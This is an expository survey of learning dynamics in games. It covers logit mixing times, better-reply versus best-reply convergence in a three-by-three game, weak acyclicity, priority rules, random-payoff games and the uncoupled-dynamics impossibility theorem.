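Even if neither standard is better, network structure affects how long the starting state influences play. Auletta and colleagues bound the mixing time by an expression exponential in β and in the network's cutwidth. The cutwidth is the largest number of links across any gap when people are lined up to make that number as small as possible. It is 2 for a ring and 2,500 for a fully linked group of 100. They prove that the fully linked group does in fact mix exponentially slowly and that the ring mixes far faster.

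A coupling argument like the one used earlier for dominant strategies bounds the mixing time on the ring. Suppose there are 100 people, two equally good standards, payoffs averaged over contacts, and β = 4.60, and that two copies of the process differ in one person's choice. With probability 1/100 that person revises next, and the copies then agree. With probability 2/100 one of the two neighbours revises, and the copies then differ in that neighbour's choice too with probability at most 0.49. This is the difference between the probability of adopting a standard when one neighbour uses it (50%) and when both do (99%). The expected number of differences therefore shrinks by at least 0.02% a round, so the mixing time is at most 30,000 rounds, or 300 revisions per person.

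In the fully linked group, one person's choice only slightly affects each of the 99 others, but near an even split these effects add up to 2.3 new differences for each one removed, so the copies drift apart. This sum equals β/2, so it exceeds 1 exactly when β is above 2, which is also where Kreindler and Young's trap appears. A group that starts on one standard needs more than 10²⁰ rounds to forget it.

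### Why the verdicts on speed differ

Studies that let the noise vanish find that well-connected populations change extremely slowly, whereas Kreindler and Young find that such populations can change within a few dozen revisions. The two kinds of study take their limits in different orders. *Selection problems in Large Deviations in Games under the logit choice protocol* (2020) distinguishes a "small noise double limit", in which noise goes to zero before the population grows, from a "large population double limit", which reverses the order.

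If the noise vanishes while the population stays the same size, only the total waste along the easiest path matters. For 100 people with a payoff gain of 100%, the formula exp(βN/6) at an error rate of 1% gives about 10³³, compared with the hundreds of millions of revisions per person calculated earlier. The formula gives a much larger number because it leaves out the fact that any of about 3 × 10²⁶ different groups of 33 people could be the first to adopt. When errors are rare enough, the number of groups makes no difference to the exponent in β. At realistic error rates it offsets most of the waste, and at an error rate of 5% it cancels the barrier entirely.

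A low barrier also does not guarantee a short wait. On a ring, the exponent that Montanari and Saberi calculate is independent of the number of people, but their result applies only when the noise is so small that even one person takes extremely long to switch while all the neighbours stay put. Ellison and Young hold the noise at a small fixed level. In their own fully mixed model, Kreindler and Young find waits of about 20 to 50 revisions per person for error rates around 5%, comparable to Ellison's simulated times for rings. The fixed-noise results are the relevant ones for predicting what a real population will do, provided that its error rate is known. That rate matters a great deal, since the threshold table shows the necessary payoff gain rising from 74% to 615% as the error rate falls from 5% to 1%.

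With enough noise and a large enough payoff gain, fast adoption does not depend on the shape of the network. Kreindler and Young (2014) showed this for networks in which everyone has the same number of contacts. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2019) extends the result with an upper bound on the expected waiting time that holds for every network. Such a bound is useful because the real network is rarely known and keeps changing.

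### Interchangeable players in other games

In Kreindler and Young's model, people are interchangeable, so the share x describes the state completely. Computer scientists and engineers have used the same simplification in other games with an exact potential. For congestion games in which everyone chooses among the same parallel roads, Shah and Shin (2010) proved that a modified logit rule comes close to the highest potential in a time that grows roughly linearly with the number of players. *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games* (Borowski and Marden, 2015) extends the result to several groups of players, each with its own actions and payoffs.

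When the potential always lies between 0 and 1, as in Maddux and colleagues' bound, the ordinary logit rule needs a β that rises with the number of players, because far more profiles produce an even split than a lopsided one. Borowski and Marden let each player revise at a rate inversely proportional to the number of players in the same group who are using the same action. The total revision rate is then the same for every action in use, and the long-run share of time spent at a given headcount depends only on its potential. The required β no longer depends on the number of players n, and the waiting time grows like n·log log n, where the players together make about n revisions per unit of time. Each player must know how many members of their own group share their current action.

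The problem can be harder when groups of players have different options. In one of Borowski and Marden's examples, n players choose among three resources. With k users, the first resource is worth 2k in total, the second 3k up to a maximum of 1.5n, and the third k. Each player's payoff is what their presence adds to the total. If everyone can use all three, the only equilibrium splits the players evenly between the first two, with a total of 2.5n. If half of the players can use only the first two and the other half only the last two, there are many equilibria, including one where the first half uses the second resource and the other half uses the third, for a total of 2n. The bound on convergence time still grows as n·log log n for a fixed number of groups, and remains roughly linear when players enter and leave slowly enough.

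The theorem's constants are very large. With one group, two actions, a margin of 0.1 and a potential that changes by at most 1 per unit of change in the shares, the theorem requires a β of about 200, and its bound contains a factor exp(3β), or about 10²⁶⁴. Borowski and Marden note that a much smaller β often works in practice.

The linear bound is consistent with the exponential waits for a new standard. It assumes a potential that stays between 0 and 1 however many players there are, so a single player's move matters less as the group grows. In Kreindler and Young's population the payoffs have a fixed size, and the potential grows in proportion to N. Rescaling it to lie between 0 and 1 without changing anyone's behaviour means multiplying β by about N, so the bound's factor exp(3β) grows exponentially with the population.

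## A three-by-three game where better replies escape a cycle and best replies do not

The games of adopting a standard, hunting and choosing roads mostly had a potential, which prevents improving moves from cycling. Without a potential, improving moves can cycle, and play may then stop under the better-reply rule but not under the best-reply rule. Marden and colleagues give a small game where this happens.

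| | L | C | R | Column player's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0 | 1, 1 | R |
| **M** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | C |
| **D** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | L |
| Row player's best reply | M | D | U | – |

The only pure equilibrium is (U, R), which is strict and gives both players 1, the highest payoff in the game. Without row U and column R, the game would be matching pennies, in which one player always wants to switch strategies.

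### The cycle and its one exit

Suppose play starts at (M, L), where the row player gets 1 and the column player gets 0. The column player's only improvement is to switch to C, which gives 1. At (M, C) the row player gets 0 and can get 1 by switching to D. At (D, C) the column player gets 0 and can get 1 by switching to L. At (D, L) the row player gets 0 and can get 1 by switching to M, which brings play back to (M, L). Each of these four moves is a best reply, so under the best-reply rule the cycle never ends.

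Three of the four profiles in the cycle have only one improving move. At (M, C) the row player has two, D and U. Moving to U gains 0.1, a tenth of the gain from D, but it takes play to (U, C), where the column player can reach the equilibrium by moving to R. The row player could also move from (U, C) to D, which returns play to the cycle.

The other four profiles lie outside the cycle, and at each of them both players can improve. One player's best reply leads to the equilibrium and the other's leads into the cycle. If the starting profile is random and a fair draw decides who moves, best replies reach the equilibrium with probability 1/3 and otherwise cycle forever. Players in the cycle average 0.5 each, half their equilibrium payoff.

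### How long better replies take

Suppose each move comes from a player drawn evenly among those who can improve, and that player chooses evenly among their better replies. Let x be the expected number of moves from (M, C) to the equilibrium. Half the time the row player picks D, and play is back at (M, C) after four moves in total. Half the time the row player picks U. The column player then moves first with probability one-half, and play stops after two moves. Otherwise the row player moves to D, and play is back at (M, C) after five. Therefore

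x = ½·(4 + x) + ¼·2 + ¼·(5 + x) = 3.75 + 0.75x,

which gives x = 15.

The number of rounds is larger, because in every profile of the cycle only one of the two players wants to move. If a fair draw picks one player each round, the wait from (M, C) averages 28 rounds. If that player also tests only one random alternative per round, the wait averages 48 rounds.

A row player who always took the smallest improvement would choose U every time and reach equilibrium sooner, in an expected 7 moves from (M, C). Here the best-reply player's extra knowledge keeps play away from the equilibrium. The size of the gain doesn't matter to better-reply players, so if U's payoff against C were 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the average would still be 15 moves. If it were 0, play could never leave the cycle.

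### What the logit rule does with a small gain

Under the logit rule, the size of the gain matters. A row player who picks U against C wastes 0.9, the difference between payoffs of 1 and 0.1. Every other departure from the cycle and every departure from the equilibrium wastes 1. The least wasteful revision tree therefore has a total waste of 0.9 for the equilibrium and 1 for each profile in the cycle, so the equilibrium is the only stochastically stable profile.

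The outcome depends on which of the two wastes is larger, as in Alós-Ferrer and Netzer's example of a cycle that best replies cannot leave, and here the two are close.

The waiting times follow from the same wastes. When β is large, the column player plays C in half the rounds of the cycle. In half of those rounds the row player revises, and chooses U with probability about exp(−0.9β). From (U, C), the column player revises before the row player half the time, which completes the escape. The chance of escaping this way is thus about ⅛·exp(−0.9β) per round, and the wait is about 8·exp(0.9β) rounds. The exits that waste 1 add ⅜·exp(−β) to the chance, which still matters at moderate β. Play leaves the equilibrium for the cycle with probability about exp(−β) per round. These rates give the following figures.

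| β | Long-run share of the equilibrium | Rounds from the cycle to the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 | 31,000 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 370 million |
| 30 | 0.74 | 3.7 trillion |
| 50 | 0.95 | 3 × 10²⁰ |

At the noise levels where the equilibrium dominates, nobody would live to see it. Players who take any improvement need about 15 moves.

A wider gap between the two wastes makes the logit rule far more effective. *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, 2011) discusses another version of matching pennies with an escape route. The winner gets 2, the escaping action pays 1, and the equilibrium pays each player 3. Escaping the cycle wastes 1 and returning to it wastes 3. At β = 4, logit play starting in the cycle reaches the equilibrium in about 400 rounds and, in the long run, spends more than 99% of its time there.

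### Weak acyclicity

A game is weakly acyclic under better replies if, from every profile, some sequence of better replies, one player moving at a time, leads to a pure equilibrium. Weak acyclicity under best replies is defined the same way, with best replies in place of better replies, and it implies weak acyclicity under better replies. The three-by-three game is weakly acyclic under better replies but not under best replies.

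Peyton Young's original 1993 definition used best replies, but most later authors use the name for the better-reply version. *Preference graphs* (2025) follows Young's usage and says that games with the better-reply property are a strict subset of those with the best-reply property. This is backwards, as the paper's own example of a game with only the better-reply property shows.

A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles that play cannot leave once it has entered, and that contains no smaller such set. Equivalently to the earlier definition, a game is weakly acyclic if every sink equilibrium is a single profile. The three-by-three game has two sink equilibria under best replies, the Nash equilibrium and the four-profile cycle, but only the Nash equilibrium under better replies.

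In a weakly acyclic game, better replies can cycle, but from every profile some sequence of better replies leads to an equilibrium. Players who choose among their better replies at random therefore reach an equilibrium eventually, with probability one. The grid below shows the fewest better replies needed to reach the equilibrium from each profile.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
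| **M** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **D** | 4 | 5 | 1 |

From (D, C), the profile farthest from the equilibrium, the first three moves are forced and the last two each have probability one-half. Play therefore reaches the equilibrium within five moves from any profile with probability at least ¼. The chance that it has not done so after 50 moves is at most (¾)¹⁰, or about 6%, and tends to zero as play continues. The same argument works in every weakly acyclic game, because there are finitely many profiles and each step of the shortest path to an equilibrium has positive probability.

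Choosing at random who moves is enough to reach equilibrium only if players would choose the moves that lead there. In the three-by-three game, only one player can improve at each step of the cycle, so the row player must also choose at random among better replies to escape it. If a game is weakly acyclic under best replies and no player has tied best replies, a random order of moves is enough for best-reply players to reach equilibrium.

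La and Pal (2015), in *Convergence to Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria Under Simple Learning Rules*, prove a general version for players who may all revise in the same round but sometimes stay put. The probability of not being at an equilibrium after t rounds is at most C·ηᵗ, for some constant C and some η below 1, and the expected time to reach one is finite. The constant η depends on the distance from the farthest profile to an equilibrium. If players sometimes misjudge which actions are better, the probability of being at an equilibrium still tends to 1, as long as the mistakes die out slowly enough.

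A finite expected wait can still be very long. In *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, Arieli and Young study large populations playing weakly acyclic games. If each person's revisions depend on shocks independent of everyone else's, the time needed to get close to equilibrium can grow exponentially with the population, even when the payoffs are simple. Shocks that hit many people together greatly shorten this time. The three-by-three game gives an idea of the difficulty. If a crowd of column players splits between L and C, U gives a row player a higher payoff than M only when more than ten elevenths of the crowd play C.

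Several families of games are weakly acyclic under best replies. Milchtaich's congestion games, where drivers have personal delays, are one example, since some sequence of best replies always leads them to an equilibrium. Another is the family of finite games that players can solve by repeatedly deleting actions that are never a best reply, as Apt and Simon (2012) prove in *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games*.

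Fabrikant and colleagues prove that a game is weakly acyclic under best replies if every subgame, a smaller game that remains after removing some actions, has exactly one pure equilibrium. The three-by-three game fails this test because removing U and R leaves matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. For two players, it is enough that every subgame has at least one pure equilibrium. With three or more players, this weaker condition is not always enough, so extra equilibria in the subgames can make play less stable.

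Weak acyclicity is easy to check in a game written out as a table, by tracing better replies backwards from the equilibria. It is very hard to check in large games described by a short formula. Mirrokni and Skopalik proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the description.

### Guaranteeing convergence by forbidding moves

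Forbidding some improving moves can guarantee that play stops, instead of leaving it to chance. In the three-by-three game, it is enough to bar the row player from switching to D. The only improving move left at (M, C) is then the row player's switch to U, and the only one at (U, C) is the column player's switch to R. Play therefore stops within five moves from any starting profile, regardless of who moves and which of the remaining improving moves they choose.

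Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, calls this a priority rule. It may remove moves but must leave at least one at every non-equilibrium profile. He proves that a game is weakly acyclic exactly when some priority rule makes cycles impossible. The proof uses a weak potential, a function that rises along at least one available move from every non-equilibrium profile, whereas an ordinary potential must rise along every available move.

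Negating the numbers in the grid above gives a weak potential. The move from (M, C) to (U, C) raises it from −2 to −1, while the best reply, moving to (D, C), lowers it to −5. Allowing only moves that raise the potential gives a priority rule without cycles.

The theorem holds separately for better and best replies. If the row player is limited to best replies, D is the only move at (M, C), and a priority rule cannot remove it. So no such rule helps best-reply players in this game.

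Apt and Simon call a rule a scheduler if it limits only who moves and leaves the choice of action to the player. Their simplest example has the following payoffs.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Y** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Better replies can cycle through the first two columns. But at (X, C) both players can improve, and if the scheduler picks the column player, that player's only improvement is to switch to R, where play stops. No scheduler can guarantee convergence in the game of Marden and colleagues, because only one player can improve at each profile of the cycle. Apt and Simon prove that for two players a scheduler can guarantee convergence only if every sequence of best replies is already finite.

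A scheduler can also reduce the number of steps when play would converge anyway. Apt and Simon report an example from a family of games where players build a network by swapping links. On tree-shaped networks with n players, improving moves in an arbitrary order can take on the order of n³ steps, and a natural scheduler cuts this to about n·log n.

A priority rule can be natural in games where players move in turn and see all earlier moves. Suppose player 1 goes left or right, and player 2 then answers yes or no. After left, the payoffs to players 1 and 2 are (2, 1) for yes and (1, 0) for no. After right, they are (3, 2) for yes and (0, 3) for no. A strategy for player 2 specifies an answer to each move.

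Every move in the following cycle is a best reply. At the start, player 1 goes left and player 2 plans to say yes to both moves. Player 1 switches to right, which raises their payoff from 2 to 3. Player 2 then switches to saying no to both moves. Saying no to right raises player 2's payoff by 1, and saying no to left does not affect it, because player 1 is not going left. Player 1 now gets 0 and moves left for a payoff of 1. Player 2 changes both answers back to yes, which returns play to the start.

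The cycle depends on player 2 changing an answer that currently makes no difference. If players may change only the decisions that play reaches, player 2 keeps saying yes to left. Player 1 then returns to left for a payoff of 2, and the process stops after three moves. Milchtaich shows that restrictions of this kind prevent cycles in every finite game with perfect information, so all such games are weakly acyclic under best replies.

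A player can follow this last rule without knowing anyone else's payoffs. Whoever bans D in the three-by-three game, however, must know where the equilibrium is and which moves lead away from it. The row player would also have to accept a gain of 0.1 when a gain of 1 is available.

### Acting on old information

Out-of-date information can let play reach an equilibrium that it would otherwise never reach. In *Simple learning in weakly acyclic games and convergence to Nash equilibria*, Pal and La (2015) let each player revise at random moments, with no two players moving at the same instant. With current information, random better replies are certain to reach an equilibrium from every start if and only if the game is weakly acyclic. With delayed payoff information, convergence is in some cases certain in a strictly larger class of games.

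Delayed payoff information can have the same effect as a simultaneous move. Pal, in *Adventures on Networks*, gives an example with three players who each choose 0 or 1. The only equilibrium is (1, 1, 1), and the only other profile from which single better replies lead to it is (0, 1, 1). At (0, 0, 0), players 2 and 3 would each gain by switching to 1 alone, but once one of them has switched, the other no longer wants to. If player 3 still has payoff information from before player 2's move, however, player 3 switches too. Play is then at (0, 1, 1), and player 1 switches to 1, reaching the equilibrium.

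La and Pal call a game generalized weakly acyclic if every profile has a path to equilibrium on which several players may switch at once, each expecting to gain by switching alone. When all players may revise in the same round, random better replies are certain to converge in these games and no others. The people at the café and the station missed each other forever because both always moved at the same time. Players who stay put with some probability eventually break such a pattern.

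Players need little information about payoffs to follow these rules. Pal assumes that a player learns only whether each alternative would have given a higher, equal or lower payoff. His example is a firm that chooses security measures and, after counting attacks and costs, can tell that another combination would have been cheaper overall.

In the three-by-three game, best-reply players do not escape the cycle by acting on outdated reports. The row player's only best replies to L and C are M and D, and the column player's only best replies to M and D are L and C. A player who best-replies to an old report of any of the four profiles therefore still chooses one of these four actions.

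### When play need not reach an equilibrium

Sets of actions that play cannot leave also describe where play ends up in games that are not weakly acyclic. A collection of action sets, one for each player, is closed under better replies if, whatever mix of these actions the others use, every action outside a player's set gives that player a lower payoff than every action inside it. A closed collection is minimal if it contains no smaller closed collection.

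In one model, people drawn from finite populations see a sample of recent play and choose an action that does at least as well against that sample as the action they compare it with. In every finite game, play converges to a minimal closed collection if people see a small enough part of the history. A strict equilibrium is the smallest possible collection of this kind.

In the three-by-three game, the only minimal collection closed under better replies is U with R. Any other choice of actions grows when we add the missing better replies. Starting from M and L, we must add C, then D, and then U, because U beats M against C. Adding U means we must also add R. Under best replies, M and D with L and C would form a second closed collection.

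Better-reply players can get stuck in a closed collection where their payoffs are far lower than at an equilibrium. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues (2024) give this game in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Z** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Better replies never lead from the four lower-right profiles to (X, L), even though both players would get 9 there. In those four profiles, one player always gets 2 and the other 1. Yongacoglu and colleagues let a player who is not playing a best reply try any action, including a worse one. At (Y, C), this lets the column player try L, and the row player's best reply is then X. They show that such a path to equilibrium exists from every profile of any two-player game with a strict equilibrium. However, a player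 must be willing to give up payoff, in this case 1, without knowing whether the move will lead to an equilibrium. They also use the name "generalized weakly acyclic", but for a different class of games than La and Pal do.

Payoffs can be described more precisely when a game is close to a potential game. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013), in *Dynamics in near-potential games*, define the distance δ between two games as the largest difference, over all players and switches, between what a player gains from a switch in one game and from the same switch in the other. The closest potential game to a given game can be found by solving a convex optimisation problem, which computers do reliably.

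They prove that if a game has h profiles and each player's gain from switching alone differs by at most δ from the gain in some potential game, better and best replies eventually stay among the profiles where no player can gain more than δh by switching alone. If play never stops, any improving move it makes infinitely often belongs to a cycle of at most h improving moves. The movers' gains around any cycle add up to zero in the potential game, so they add up to at most δh in the actual game. No gain in the cycle is negative, so none can exceed that total.

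In their example, two colleagues each choose to work, shirk at the office or shirk at home. Each gets 90 if both work. The game is at distance δ = 1 from a potential game and has h = 9 profiles, so play ends where nobody can gain more than 9. Only the profile in which both work meets that condition, which shows without tracing any paths that play must reach it. The logit rule also selects this profile as the noise vanishes. Candogan and colleagues prove that the potential at a stochastically stable profile is within 4δ(h − 1) of its maximum. That margin is 32 here, and no other profile has a potential above 48.

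The bound is useful only when δh is small compared with the payoffs. The four moves in the cycle of the three-by-three game each gain 1, a total of 4, so the game is at least 1 away from every potential game. With nine profiles, the theorem then shows at best that nobody can gain more than 9 by switching, but no switch gains more than 1.

In games far from potential games, tiny changes in payoffs can also determine whether play settles. Candogan and colleagues give a two-by-two game in which better replies reach an equilibrium where the row player gets a small positive payoff θ and would get 0 by switching. If θ is replaced by −θ, the equilibrium disappears and better replies cycle forever, and one player gains 2 at one of the steps.

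## Games with random payoffs: how often better and best replies find an equilibrium

In the three-by-three game, better replies escape a cycle that best replies never leave. To find out how common such games are, researchers fill payoff tables with random numbers and work out how often each rule reaches an equilibrium.

In a random two-player game, each player has K actions and every payoff is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The choice of distribution doesn't matter, because better and best replies depend only on how players rank their payoffs. A profile is an equilibrium if it gives the row player the highest payoff in its column and the column player the highest payoff in its row. Each condition holds with probability 1/K, and there are K² profiles, so a game has one pure equilibrium on average. For large K, the number of equilibria is approximately Poisson with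 mean 1, so the chance of having none is about 1/e, or 37%. No rule can therefore settle at a pure equilibrium in more than about 63% of large games.

### How best replies run into their own tracks

A player who has just made a best reply has no reason to move until the other player does, so the two take turns. Suppose the row player has just moved to a row not visited before. The column player's best reply is then equally likely to be any of the K columns. With probability 1/K it is the current column, and play has reached an equilibrium. If it is another column visited earlier, both players repeat their earlier replies and play cycles forever. If it is a new column, the path continues.

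Every two moves use up one more row and one more column, so a repeat becomes increasingly likely. The same effect gives a group of only 23 people an even chance of a shared birthday. Amiet and colleagues prove that the path is still running after 2s moves with probability at most exp(−s²/K). Summing these probabilities shows that the path visits at most about √(πK) new profiles on average, and each is an equilibrium with probability 1/K. Adding 1/K for the start, the probability of reaching an equilibrium is at most 1/K + √(π/K), which is 0.187 for K = 100.

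Heinrich and colleagues give an exact formula for this probability. Wiese and Heinrich (2020), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, give one for a stricter test, that best replies reach an equilibrium from every starting profile. The formulas yield these figures:

| Actions per player | Game has an equilibrium | Best replies reach one from a random start | Best replies reach one from every start |
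|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 67.2% | 48.2% | 38.7% |
| 100 | 63.6% | 16.9% | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

When each player has 100 actions, the path visits about 17 new profiles on average before it reaches an equilibrium or starts to repeat. About 17% of paths reach an equilibrium. The other 83% end in a cycle, in some cases because the game has no equilibrium. About 15% of all paths end in a cycle of four profiles, 9% in a cycle of ten and 3% in a cycle of twenty.

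Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) find in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* that a large game with K actions per player has on average about 1/k cycles with 2k profiles. Cycles of ten profiles are only a fifth as common as equilibria, but play is more than half as likely to end in one as in an equilibrium, because play reaches longer cycles from more starting profiles. The longest cycle has length of order √K. The total number of cycles, counting each equilibrium as one, grows only like half the natural logarithm of K, and averages about 2.7 when K is 100.

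Random zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, have about as many cycles of each length as games with independent payoffs, but they almost never have a pure equilibrium. When each player has ten actions, only about one in 9,000 does.

### Why better replies rarely get stuck

Amiet and colleagues prove that better replies chosen at random reach an equilibrium with probability 1 − 1/e, up to an error of order 1/K. These replies succeed in almost every large game that has an equilibrium.

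A trap is a sink equilibrium with more than one profile, so play that enters it never settles. The smallest trap has four profiles, formed by two rows and two columns, and play cycles through them as in matching pennies. A given cycle of this kind occurs under best replies if, in each of its two rows and two columns, the mover's best reply is the next profile in the cycle. Each of these four conditions has probability 1/100 when K is 100. Over all choices of rows, columns and direction, this gives an average of 0.49 such cycles per game.

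For a four-profile cycle to trap better replies, the next profile must again be the mover's best option, and the current profile must also be the second best, or the mover could go elsewhere. Both conditions hold with probability 1/9,900 in each row and column. On average, there is about one four-profile trap per 196 million games.

Larger traps are unlikely for another reason when the game has an equilibrium. If the equilibrium is in row R, the column player can switch to it from anywhere in that row, so no trap can include a profile in row R. The row player must therefore lose by switching to R at every profile in a trap. This is like a coin toss at each profile, so the chance that it holds for twenty profiles in one row is about one in a million. The proof allows for every pair of rows and columns, and deals separately with traps spread thinly over many rows. The probability that a game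 has both an equilibrium and a trap falls faster than 1/K².

The theorem does not cover speed. Better-reply play moves around the payoff table until it happens to reach the equilibrium. By a rough estimate, this takes on the order of a thousand moves when K is 100 and there is one equilibrium. Best replies reach it less often, but when they do, they take no more than a few dozen moves.

### When players' interests partly coincide

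When payoffs are independent, one player's payoff at a profile gives no information about the other's. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2024) relax this assumption in *Best-response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*. At each profile, the column player receives the same payoff as the row player with probability p and an independent payoff otherwise, so p = 0 gives the independent case and p = 1 gives a common-interest game, in which the shared payoff is an exact potential.

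For any fixed p above zero, the probability that best replies reach an equilibrium tends to 1 as K grows. When the row player makes a best reply, the new payoff is the highest of K numbers. With probability p the column player receives the same payoff, which is then also the highest in its row with probability about one-half. Each move therefore reaches an equilibrium with probability at least about p/2, however large K is, compared with 1/K when payoffs are independent.

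The path needs about 2/p moves to reach an equilibrium, but it revisits an earlier point after a number of moves proportional to √K. K must therefore be large compared with 1/p² for the path to be likely to succeed. With p = 0.1 and K = 100, a game has about six equilibria on average. By a rough calculation, best replies find one about 60% of the time, compared with 17% at p = 0.

At p = 1, best replies take e − 1, or about 1.72, moves on average when K is large. After t moves, the current payoff is the highest of roughly tK payoffs. The next player can improve only if one of about K further payoffs is higher, which has probability 1/(t + 1). The chance that play continues after t moves is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 × … × 1/(t + 1). The average number of moves is the sum of these chances over t = 0, 1, 2, …, which is 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + … = e − 1.

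### Three or more players: the order of moves

With two players, the order of moves does not affect where best replies end. After the first move, at most one player wants to move, and nothing changes if a random draw picks the other. Compared with taking turns, random draws only double the average number of rounds.

With three players, two may want to move at the same profile, and the order then determines which path play takes. Under a fixed rotation, each move depends only on the current profile and whose turn it is, so if play returns to a profile on the same player's turn, it repeats forever. Under a random order, a different player may move the next time play reaches that profile, which can take play out of the cycle. Heinrich and colleagues give a three-player game with two actions each in which rotation keeps play in a cycle of four profiles, while under a random order play always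 reaches the equilibrium eventually.

They prove that rotation almost always fails in large games. Let q be the number of combinations of the other players' actions that a player can face, taking the player for whom it is smallest. For n players, the probability of reaching an equilibrium under rotation is at most

6n·√(log q) ÷ √q.

For forty players with two actions each, q is 2³⁹ and the bound is 0.17%. When players move in random order, the probability of reaching an equilibrium tends to about 63% as the number of players grows, so best replies succeed in almost every game that has one. Amiet, Collevecchio, Scarsini and Zhong proved this in 2021 for games with two actions per player. Heinrich and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with more actions, even with only three players.

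They also simulated orders between these extremes, in which players move according to a list that repeats forever and names some of them several times. Play reached an equilibrium more often with longer lists, but took longer on average when it did.

### Connected games

Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, explain why best replies in random order work so well. They call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and best replies can lead from any non-equilibrium profile to every pure equilibrium. Every connected game is weakly acyclic under best replies, so best replies in random order reach an equilibrium with probability one.

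A game is connected if best-reply moves can lead from any profile that is not an equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. Among games without ties that have a pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected shrinks exponentially as players are added, provided the number of players is large compared with the number of actions. With n players and k actions each, about n/k of the players in a typical profile are already playing a best reply, and the others want to switch. When n/k is large, a typical profile therefore has many moves leading in and many leading out, and nearly all such profiles can reach each other. Every player has moves that lead into an equilibrium, so these profiles can reach it too.

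The situation is different when the number of players is fixed and the number of actions K grows, because most profiles are then not a best reply for any player. For this case, Johnston and colleagues work backwards from an equilibrium. A line is a set of profiles that differ only in one player's action. With three players, an equilibrium lies on three lines, and a single best reply leads to it from every other profile on them. Each of those profiles also lies on two other lines and is the best reply on each with probability 1/K. A line has about K profiles, so on average players can reach it by a best reply from about two other lines, each of those from about two more, and so on.

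This is a branching process, like a family tree in which each person has two children on average. The branch from one line dies out with probability 0.203. All three branches die out with probability 0.203³, or about 0.0084, and then only a few profiles lead to the equilibrium. Otherwise the tree keeps growing until every non-equilibrium profile leads to the equilibrium.

Among games with an equilibrium, the share that are not connected therefore tends to about 1.32% for three players and 0.002% for four. Some of these games have another equilibrium that best replies can reach from all the other profiles, so play still settles at an equilibrium. By the same theorem, only about 0.5% of three-player games with an equilibrium lack such an equilibrium.

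With two players, each line leads back to only one other line on average, and a branching process with this average always dies out. Few profiles therefore lead to any given equilibrium in large two-player games, which agrees with the result of Amiet and colleagues. These findings also make Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem less restrictive in practice. The theorem shows that no simple uncoupled rule settles in every game with a pure equilibrium, but the games in which best replies fail are rare among random games with three or more players.

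Connectedness also makes the stochastically stable equilibria easier to find. Once one player has left an equilibrium, best replies can lead to any other equilibrium with no further waste, so only the waste of the first departure counts, as in the stag hunt. In a connected game, someone who controls the order of moves can also steer best-reply players from any non-equilibrium profile to any equilibrium.

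Play may take a long time to reach an equilibrium even when a path to one exists. With 20 players and two actions each, the probability that the other 19 players are all already playing best replies after one player makes a best reply is 1 in 524,288. Play in random order should therefore need about half a million moves. Johnston and colleagues do not determine how fast play reaches equilibrium, but they expect exponential time for a version in which each player revises with some probability every round.

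### How far random games resemble real ones

These results give equal weight to every way in which players could rank the profiles, and under that weighting very few games have a potential. Suppose there are ten players with two actions each. Fixing the actions of eight players leaves a two-by-two game between the other two, and with probability 1/8 its better replies form a cycle, as in matching pennies. A game with a potential cannot contain such a cycle. There are 256 ways to fix the eight players' actions, and the resulting two-by-two games have independent payoffs, so the chance that none of them has a cycle is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵. The probability that the whole game has a potential is therefore at most about 10⁻¹⁵.

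Yet the choice of roads has a potential, because the delays with one, two and three cars come from the same schedule for every driver. In a random game, the payoff from road A when one other driver is there is independent of the payoff when two are. Games with a potential can be a tiny share of all possible games and still include many of those that people face.

Johnston and colleagues show that their result also holds within any class that makes up at least a fixed fraction of the games with an equilibrium, however many players there are. The theorem gives no information about congestion games and other games with a potential, because their share shrinks to zero as players are added. Johnston and colleagues suggest separately studying games on networks and games in which payoffs depend only on how many players choose each action. Their theorem also excludes ties, which are common when players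 move in turn, as in the game where player 2 answers yes or no.

In large two-player games, best replies fail when payoffs are exactly independent, but any fixed amount of common interest between the players reverses this result. With strictly opposed interests, there is usually no pure equilibrium, so better replies fail too. Karelas and colleagues describe simulations by Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer in which payoffs ranged from zero-sum to common-interest. Across this range, a game's best-reply cycles predicted whether several other learning rules would settle, including rules in which players reinforce actions that have earned high payoffs.

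## When players do not know each other's payoffs: an impossibility theorem and its limits

Johnston and colleagues showed that best replies in random order reach a pure equilibrium in almost every random game with three or more players that has one. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, proved that no equally simple rule reaches one in every such game.

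Their theorem is about uncoupled rules, which use a player's own payoffs and the observed play but not the other players' payoffs. Without this restriction the problem would be trivial, because players who knew all the payoffs could work out an equilibrium and play it. The rule must also be stationary, meaning that it does not change over time, because otherwise players could use the early rounds to signal their payoffs through their actions. It uses only the last round's actions from the history of play. Players may randomise, and all of them may revise in the same round.

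No such rule leads play to a pure equilibrium and keeps it there, with probability one, in every game that has a pure equilibrium.

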